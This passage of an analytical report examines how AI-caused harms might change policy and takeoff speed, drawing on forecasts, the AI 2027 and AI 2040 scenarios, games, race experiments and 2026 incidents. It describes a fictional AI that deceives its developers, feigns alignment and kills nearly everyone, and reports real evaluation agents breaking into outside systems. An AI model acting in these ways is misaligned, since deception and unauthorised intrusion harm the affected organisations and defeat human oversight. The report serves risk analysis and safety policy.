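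These prices are less informative about feedback than they appear, because the question counts an event as a warning shot only if companies respond to it. An 18 percent price could mean that a shocking event was 90 percent likely and had a 20 percent chance of changing the companies' behavior, or that it was 20 percent likely and had a 90 percent chance of doing so. In the first case a safety campaigner should work on how companies respond, but in the second the response may have little room for improvement.

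The definition is also narrow. At least two of the organizations that change direction must come from a list of six, which includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. Gradual changes don't count, and neither does a government response that doesn't change the companies' priorities. One trader suggested that OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might qualify. Another replied that the wait continued a gradual trend and that no single event had obviously prompted it.

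Two separate markets would be more useful. In the first, traders would bet on whether a specified harm will happen, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. In the second, they would bet on whether companies or governments will slow AI development within a year of that harm, and all bets would be cancelled if the harm never happened. The second market's price would be an estimate of the chance of a slowdown after the harm. Estimating how much of that slowdown the harm caused would still require a comparison with a similar world where the harm didn't happen.

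## Written scenarios, simulation games and race experiments

A written scenario usually tells the story that a conditional forecast leaves out, but gives no numerical estimate. Each event follows from earlier ones, so the scenario is a single path through a sequential model. It can include feedback that most numerical models omit, such as an accident in one chapter starting a race in the next.

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known written scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director and a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare that the story was the group's "best guess at each moment" of what would most likely happen next.

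Choosing the most likely next event at every step doesn't necessarily produce the most likely scenario. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a race starts and a 40 percent chance of a pause. The race could continue in three ways, with chances of 40, 30 and 30 percent, while the pause has one continuation with a 90 percent chance. A writer who picks the most likely event at each step will choose the race and reach a scenario with a 24 percent probability, although one that goes through the pause has a 36 percent probability.

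Any detailed scenario is also unlikely, because every step in it must happen. A scenario can therefore show how a disaster might change a takeoff, but not how often it would.

Some sets of scenarios take speed and polarity as inputs, as the fixed-weight method does. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one actor dominates. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for British policymakers, combines six uncertainties into five narratives. Even with only two outcomes per uncertainty, there would be 64 combinations, so the five narratives are a selection. They are for testing plans and have no weights.

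### A theft, a leak and two endings

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The US government tightens security at the company and authorizes cyberattacks on its Chinese rival. The theft intensifies the race and leaves China only a few months behind.

Later that year, OpenBrain automates AI research, and its researchers find evidence that their newest system is misaligned and has been deceiving them. A whistleblower tells the press. After a public outcry, government officials join a committee that oversees the company, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using the system.

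In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the system, largely because China is so close behind. The company fixes the visible problems, and the system designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to humans. The AIs pretend to be aligned until people have given them so much power that they no longer need to, and then they kill nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. The government pools computing power from other American companies to protect the lead. Humans stay in control, but a very small group holds most of that control.

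The two endings share the same history up to the committee's decision, including the same misaligned system. This makes them more informative than two unrelated stories, since an easier alignment problem can't explain why the slowdown ending is safer. But the endings also differ in later events that the decision didn't guarantee, such as the outside researchers' success.

In the story, one early event also changes the response to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak like this one leads to a slowdown 60 percent of the time if the leading country is far ahead, but only 30 percent of the time if a rival has just stolen its best model. Preventing the theft would then double the chance that the leak leads to a slowdown. A model of how governments respond to warning shots would miss this benefit of better security if it left out the theft.

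In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). That is a good record for the story's account of technical progress, but it is not yet evidence about how a committee would vote.

### A deal with no disaster before it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It specifies what the US government does, then predicts what would follow. In the notation used earlier for conditional forecasts, it concerns P(outcome | do(deal)), the chance of an outcome if someone could make the deal happen. Even knowing that probability exactly would not tell us how likely the deal is.

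In this story, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without intervention. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028, the data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget and AI is the biggest election issue. In 2029, the president proposes a deal to China. China's leaders are worried about unrest, job losses, rogue superintelligence and what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

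The two countries declare their stocks of AI chips, send inspectors to each other's data centers and pause all new training. Most of the world joins them within a year. Research resumes in 2030, nearly all of it in public view, and continues until 2035, when AI matches top experts in every field. Governments then pause capability growth for several years to allow for alignment research, and the careful advance to superintelligence resumes in 2040.

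The yearly steps that Hamamoto describes include no disaster. Governments slow down because of what they foresee and what voters demand. In this report's earlier worked examples, restraint of this kind reduced risk more than restraint that began only after a disaster.

Kokotajlo now doubts the story's order of events, in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He thinks serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and make a deal easier to reach. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. If so, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, and Gan's model of a careful leader and a reckless follower would overstate how much a limit on the leader helps the follower catch up.

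### When a slowdown stores up a faster race

A deal that collapses could leave the world in more danger than before the deal. In *AI 2040*, countries keep building data centers during the slowdown. If a conflict over Taiwan then ended the inspections, each side would suspect the other of racing and would probably start racing too, with perhaps a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began.

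Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make research about three times as fast, so speed would grow roughly with the square root of computing power. A hundredfold increase would make research ten times as fast, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year when the countries signed the deal would last about five weeks after the collapse.

The plan's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either country can trigger switches that destroy the new data centers. In case someone tampers with the switches, the United States builds its new centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would destroy the machines rather than let the rival take them. If the arrangement collapsed, both sides would therefore return to roughly the computing power they started with.

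Algorithmic progress can't be undone, since nobody can make researchers forget a published discovery. The plan therefore steers progress toward larger training runs and away from better algorithms. A scenario tree based on this story would need a branch in which the deal collapses and takeoff is much faster than the one the deal prevented. A model that treats the braking response as permanent, as the simplest worked example did, would leave out that branch.

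### How likely the authors think it is

*AI 2040* also sketches the alternatives to its recommended Plan A. In a supplement, Eli Lifland estimated what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029, and five authors estimated how likely each plan is. Takeoff here means the period from the full automation of coding to AI that could take over.

| Plan | American response | Length of takeoff | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance of this plan |
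|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | Leading laboratory spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

The comparison gives no such figures for Plan S, an indefinite halt. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

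In this table, the same technology leads to a takeoff of one year or six years depending on how governments respond, so forecasters need a view on politics to decide how much weight to give a fast takeoff.

The estimates of takeover risk differ far more for racing (Plan D) than for the slowdown (Plan A). Under Plan A they range from 19 to 30 percent, while under Plan D Ryan Greenblatt's is 45 percent and Kokotajlo's is 90. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce the risk by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates, but by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Even if the two agreed on how a disaster would change policy, they would still disagree about how much that change would reduce the risk.

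In the Lawfare interview, recorded in August 2026, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his odds of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut those of Plan D from 30 to 20 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. He also mentioned another encouraging event, so the change in his odds can't be credited to the break-in alone. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked in a letter for the ability to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

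Plan A gained less than half of the probability that Plan D lost. If the other 7 points went to Plans B, C+ and C, Lifland's risk estimates imply that the total chance of takeover fell by roughly 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points. But this calculation assumes that the risk under each plan stayed the same. An incident in which AI agents escaped their tests could also suggest that every plan is more dangerous than it seemed, and an increase of about 3 points in the risk under every plan would cancel the reduction.

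### Moving between four trajectories

Governance researchers have also described four broad trajectories for AI: light-touch regulation much like today's, a US national project, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI programs, and a coordinated halt backed by the means to shut down dangerous development. Some who expect human extinction by default consider only the halt acceptable.

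In *AI 2040*, Plan D is close to light touch and Plan S is close to the halt, while Plan B starts as a national project and turns into sabotage. Plan A fits none of these scenarios well, because development continues under supervision.

The four trajectories look like alternatives, but the written scenarios show the world moving from one to another:

| Starting point | Event | What follows |
|---|---|---|
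| Light touch | China steals a leading American model (AI 2027) | Closer government control and attempted sabotage |
| Light touch | AI becomes the main election issue (Plan A) | A verified slowdown |
| National project | Other countries can't check what it is doing (Plan B) | Cyberattacks, then physical sabotage |
| Pause by the leading laboratory | Competitors catch up (Plan C) | A renewed race |
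| Coordinated halt | The agreement breaks down (Plan S) | A renewed race |

A single future could include two years of a national project, then a year under threat of sabotage, and finally a halt. Counting it under all three scenarios would make the weights add up to more than 100 percent, and counting it only under the halt would leave out the earlier stages. A forecaster who gives the national project a 30 percent weight must therefore say what date that weight applies to.

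Yearly transition probabilities would avoid this. *AI 2040* says even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. A constant 7 percent chance of collapse each year would give a 52 percent chance over ten years. The modeler could then ask what would raise or lower the 7 percent, such as the discovery of a secret training run.

A national AI project may be easier to reach than the scenarios suggest. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* argued that once voters were angry about AI, the simplest promise a candidate could make would be to take over the companies. Plan B merges the major American laboratories under the president as part of a contest with China. The commenter's route starts with domestic anger, so it could lead to a national project even if relations with China were good.

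None of the events in the table is an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. The scenarios cover theft, elections and broken agreements in more detail than the kind of disaster described at the start of this report.

### What happens when people play it out

In a simulation game, the players choose what happens next and can surprise the person who wrote the opening. In Intelligence Rising, the most extensively reported game about AI, teams play governments and AI companies, and facilitators work out the results of their decisions. In 2025, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues published lessons from 43 games played over four years.

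Races tended to destabilize the simulated world. International agreements came up repeatedly, but players had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. The observation about crises is the closest the games come to showing feedback between risks and takeoff, but it rests on patterns the facilitators saw recur rather than a measurement of how often players slowed down or raced after an incident.

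Even exact counts would not give real-world probabilities. Facilitators help decide whether a crisis occurs, so its frequency reflects how they run the game. In the notation of the sequential method, they set P(e), the chance of an early harm. The players' choices provide, at best, evidence about P(s | e), the chance of each scenario after that harm. This evidence is limited because players know that nobody will die or lose an election, and they may have come because they already worry about AI.

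The samples are also small. If players slowed development in about half of 43 independent games, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Games that share facilitators and rules are not fully independent, so the true margin would be wider.

Kokotajlo uses the Battle of Midway to show what games are good for. Before the battle in 1942, Japanese commanders rehearsed their attack. In one rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans had his fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they won in much the same way. One game out of several could not give reliable odds, but it revealed a weakness in the plan.

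The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote AI 2027. That probably made the story more realistic, but it also means similar exercises can't serve as an independent check on it. If players in a later game behave like the characters in AI 2027, that may be because earlier players helped shape the characters or because the later players have read the story.

A game could measure feedback if its organizers ran two versions, identical except for an early attack in one, and randomly assigned players to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison that used role-play, a RAND Corporation exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to their plans. With 20 games in each version and about half of all games ending in a slowdown, the slowdown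 rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points or more to stand out clearly from chance. The result would also describe only the behavior of players, who may not act as presidents would.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave up realism for experimental control in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online, matched them in pairs and had each person run a company in a race to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development.

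Choosing Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned the company 1.4 more points per round, whatever its rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the companies split the points if they tied.

The danger came at the end. A winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of this was

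q = m × (Unsafe rounds / total rounds)

where m was the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, and the data supported none of them. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later to test a prediction of their model.

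The findings in the title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that the main hypotheses had failed. Such analyses are more likely to pick up patterns due to chance. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. For someone who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For example, a 50 percent chance would become 65 percent.

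The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that excluded players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same estimates suggest that each step of lead instead raised the odds by nearly a fifth. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" therefore accurately describes only some of the situations in the game.

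The rules could also explain this without fear, because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. Someone too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the extra 1.4 points each time without any risk. By contrast, a real company that is losing a race to build dangerous AI could still have an accident that ruins it and everyone else.

We can learn little about shared disasters from the experiment, because each player's risk was private and a reckless company could hurt its rival only by winning. Setbacks also came only after the last round, when nobody could respond to them, so no early harm could make both players stop. The experiment does suggest that people match a rival's recklessness, which is one way for a single unsafe decision to spread through a race.

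Adding an accident to these experiments would be fairly simple. In some races, chosen at random, an accident halfway through could cost both players part of their earnings before they continue. Comparing their later choices with those in races without an accident would show whether shared harm makes people slow down or speed up, at least for small stakes. A further version could tell players whose technology caused the accident, since in Tan's model, learning that a rival's technology is unsafe speeds up deployment, while learning that one's own is unsafe delays it.

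### Putting a price on invented catastrophes

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to turn written scenarios into numerical estimates. It borrows from American terrorism insurance, where the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One request describes a car bomb in Atlanta and specifies the street corner, the time of day, the amount of radioactive cesium and the wind direction.

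For AI, one team would write a similarly detailed catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would then estimate how often such an event should happen and how much damage it would do. The organizers would add the result to their running estimate, publish it and commission another story. The expected loss per year is

L = Σₖ λₖ × ξₖ

where λₖ is the yearly frequency of catastrophe k and ξₖ is the average loss when it happens. A catastrophe expected once in 500 years that would cost $1 trillion adds $2 billion a year. An analyst who had only a 20 percent chance of thinking of it would, on average, leave out $1.6 billion of that.

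Separating the writers from the underwriters is the best part of the proposal. A vivid story can make an event seem likely, and people who did not write it are better placed to call it far-fetched. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters can also be wrong, and that nobody can check their answers against catastrophes that have not happened.

Carpenter and colleagues represent each story as a graph and look for pivotal moments before the disaster when a different action would have prevented it. In their example of a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway, a government that noticed the attacker's questions to an AI model could search laboratories before anyone made the poison.

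The formal model allows no such influence between stories. It treats catastrophes as a Poisson process, which is memoryless, so an attack this year does not change the chance of another next year. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this assumption may fit a scheming AI, which would avoid becoming predictable after a first incident. But they concede that real events are more likely to be self-exciting, as when one newly discovered software flaw leads to a series of attacks.

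A standard way to give such a model memory is to let each event raise the rate for a while:

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ α × e^(−b(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of each earlier event, α is the jump in the rate after an event and b is how quickly the jump fades. If μ is 10 percent a year, α is 20 percentage points and b is 1 per year, each event causes 0.2 further events on average, and the long-run rate is 10 / (1 − 0.2), or 12.5 percent a year.

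A memoryless model with a rate of 12.5 percent would get the long-run total right. But just after an attack it would still give 12.5 percent, when the true rate was at least 30 percent. That error would be acceptable for an insurer setting premiums for the next fifty years, but not for a government deciding what to do the following week.

This version still connects harms only to other harms. To include feedback on takeoff, it would need rates that depend on how fast AI is advancing and how many projects are near the frontier, and both of these would have to depend on how governments responded to the last attack. Underwriters could start by pricing each story under current conditions, then assuming a recent attack led to a halt, and then assuming the same attack led to a race.

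## What incidents since 2023 reveal about the feedback

An underwriter pricing the aftermath of an invented attack would want to know what followed real ones. Real incidents are easier to learn from if a modeler splits the feedback into three links. A harm provokes a reaction from the public or officials. The reaction leads to binding restraint, meaning a limit that a company can't drop at will. The restraint then changes the pace of AI development or the distance between competitors. The earlier formula for a harm that acts only through policy then gains a third factor, and the change in the probability of a fast takeoff is

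Δ₁ × Δ₂ × Δ₃

Here Δ₁ is how much the harm raises the chance of a strong reaction, Δ₂ is how much that reaction raises the chance of binding restraint, and Δ₃ is how much the restraint changes the chance of a fast takeoff. With invented values of 60, 20 and −30 percentage points, the harm makes a fast takeoff 3.6 points less likely. If the restraint lowered the chance of a fast takeoff by only 2 points, the total reduction would be about a quarter of a point, even with a strong reaction.

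Three episodes from 2026 each say something about part of this chain.

| Case | Harm to reaction | Reaction to binding restraint | Restraint to pace or polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 12 to July 1 | No known harm came first | Binding, but prompted by fear of harm | Predictions only |
| Disclosures that models broke into outside systems, from July 21 | Fast reaction inside the industry | No public binding limit so far | No evidence |
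| Anthropic's training delay, November to January | No incident prompted it, according to the company | Voluntary | A simulated estimate |

None of them follows a single harm through all three links, and none measures a change in polarity.

### From harm to reaction

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own test records on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24 it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, and it published them on July 30.

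Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for slowing the whole industry. He acknowledged that it had hurt no one and done minimal economic damage. But he treated it as a warning shot, because he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet.

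This is reasonable evidence that a nearly harmless incident can provoke a strong reaction among people who build AI. It is harder to say how much of the wider alarm it caused. The AI Futures Project dates the open letter from more than 1,000 AI company employees to the week before August 5, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, but a letter with that many signatures may have been in preparation before the disclosure. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) traces a surge of public attention in September to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. In a post that drew 172 million views, the researcher accused the leading companies of racing to superintelligence. The earlier incidents may have made people more receptive, but nobody can observe how much attention the post would have received without them.

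Feedback can start only when somebody notices the harm, so ordering incidents by when they happened can also mislead. One of the Anthropic break-ins happened in January and at least one more in April, but Anthropic did not discover the April incident until July or the January one until August. Neither can explain the government's export controls in June, though a dataset ordered by when incidents happened would make those controls look like a quick response to both.

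Discoveries also clustered because people had started looking. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and missed the January case, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A modeler who fitted a self-exciting process to the disclosure dates could wrongly infer that the break-ins themselves were clustered.

A modeler would probably have classified these incidents as accidents in July and as misalignment by September, because Anthropic's account of them changed during the investigation. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when they did. By September, it had concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. One model still attacked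 after researchers edited its transcript to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation.

How people interpret an incident affects the later links in the feedback. People who see an operational failure will fix the test environment, while people who see misalignment have a reason to slow development. Anthropic's July report recommended tighter controls on testing. Its September assessment also supported pacing the industry, though much else had happened by then.

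### From reaction to binding restraint

The clearest binding restraint of the year came before any of these disclosures. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. According to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the Commerce Department's action as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5.

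The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. If that is right, officials restrained a company because of a harm they expected, and the case shows that governments can act quickly without a disaster. However, a comment accompanying Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was not especially frightened by the model and was continuing a feud with Anthropic over safeguards on military uses. In that case, the withdrawal would be almost no evidence of how governments respond to danger.

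It is also unclear how many binding restraints there were. The June order says it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the most important clause in the text. Just Security adds that a mandatory system would have needed a statutory basis, and the order invoked none. Yet Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the government. A modeler would count one binding restraint that month if "binding" means having legal force, but might count two if it means that the company could not realistically have refused.

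The July disclosures have led to less change that people outside government can see. The White House accord in September was voluntary, and at a panel on the failures, LawAI, a legal research institute, was still calling for mandatory incident reporting. The government may have done more in private. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and declined to publish it. But the June order had already called for a framework, and outsiders can't tell whether the disclosure changed its contents.

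Officials who respond weakly to small incidents may still respond strongly to a large one. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one happens within six months. This assumes something like a threshold of severity, below which officials mostly talk and above which they might act. If there is one, scaling up the response to a small incident would mispredict the response to a large one, and the 2026 cases can't show where the threshold lies.

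### From restraint to pace

The June controls restricted access to finished models for 19 days. Stratfor warned at the time that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, which would affect both pace and polarity. This was a prediction, and the effects of such a short interruption would be hard to detect in any measure of progress.

In November, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This doesn't rule out that restraint had an effect, because development might have been even faster without it.

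The best estimate for this link concerns a voluntary measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Earlier harm may still have played some part, since two months before, he had used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for slowing down.

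The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of its length. The estimate comes from the group's simulation model of AI takeoff, in which the delay affects pretraining while other research and development continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

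A six-week wait for a new model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the next model would make research 7 percent faster. Work that takes 42 days with the current model would take about 39 with the new one, so a 42-day wait sets research back by about three days, as long as researchers keep working with the current model and lose nothing else. If the next model would double the speed of research, the same wait would set it back by three weeks. A delay late in a takeoff, when each new model speeds up research much more, could therefore matter far more than the same delay today.

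The group's model predicts larger effects from a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new frontier model for AI research. Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
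| 60- to 90-day wait, throughout takeoff | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the same takeoff model, so it is not independent confirmation. The result illustrates why a restriction's length is a poor guide to its effect. A two-week wait that applies to every new model slows the takeoff several times as much as a single six-week delay in pretraining.

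A limit on pretraining can also lose some of its effect after it ends. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a cap on how well models may predict text after pretraining. Like the deal in *AI 2040*, the cap could lead to faster progress once it ends. Companies would keep discovering algorithms that they could not fully use while the cap was in force. The three still think the cap would be worthwhile, because the time gained may outweigh the faster progress later.

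Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a rival that starts its next training run six weeks earlier might gain on its competitors even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities at nearly the same time. In that case, the delay would affect polarity more than pace, but nobody has measured this.

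What would have happened without the delay is also uncertain. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, even an estimated delay of 2 to 3 days would be too high. Another commenter pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down in ways the pretraining estimate doesn't cover.

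### Why more of the same data would not be enough

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported break-ins or other unauthorized actions by models between July 21 and August 4. If a modeler counts these as three harms, each followed by a strong reaction, they are compatible at the 95 percent confidence level with any probability of a strong reaction above about 37 percent. But the reports were not independent, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. If they count as a single case, any probability above 5 percent fits.

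More cases would narrow that range but wouldn't solve a second problem, that growing capabilities cause both incidents and rules. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that agents had broken into Hugging Face. These reasons are connected, because more capable agents are also better at breaking into systems. Suppose progress is rapid in half of all years and slow in the other half. In a rapid year, the chance of an incident is 80 percent and the chance of new rules is 50 percent. In a slow year, those chances are 20 and 10 percent. Even if incidents had no effect on rules, rules would appear in 42 percent of years with an incident and 18 percent of years without one. A modeler who ignored the pace of progress would wrongly attribute that difference of 24 percentage points to incidents.

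Acting in anticipation of harm can hide the effect that actual harm has on restraint. If a regulator recognizes eight of ten dangerous models in advance and restricts them, then restricts the other two after they cause harm, restraint follows in all ten cases. Comparing the cases with and without harm would therefore suggest that harm makes no difference, even though the regulator restricted two of the models only because of the harm. The June controls, the training delay and the 2023 reporting requirement for large training runs may all be anticipatory responses of this kind.

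None of these cases killed thousands of people, so they can't show how people would respond to a disaster on that scale. The public and officials might demand action that they never considered after a break-in at a software company. They might also speed up AI development, as players do in Tan's model when a rival's technology is to blame. Evidence from other fields suggests how long a binding response might take. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis, in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. If an 18-month takeoff began on the day of a disaster, it would end before a law that took as long to pass could take effect.
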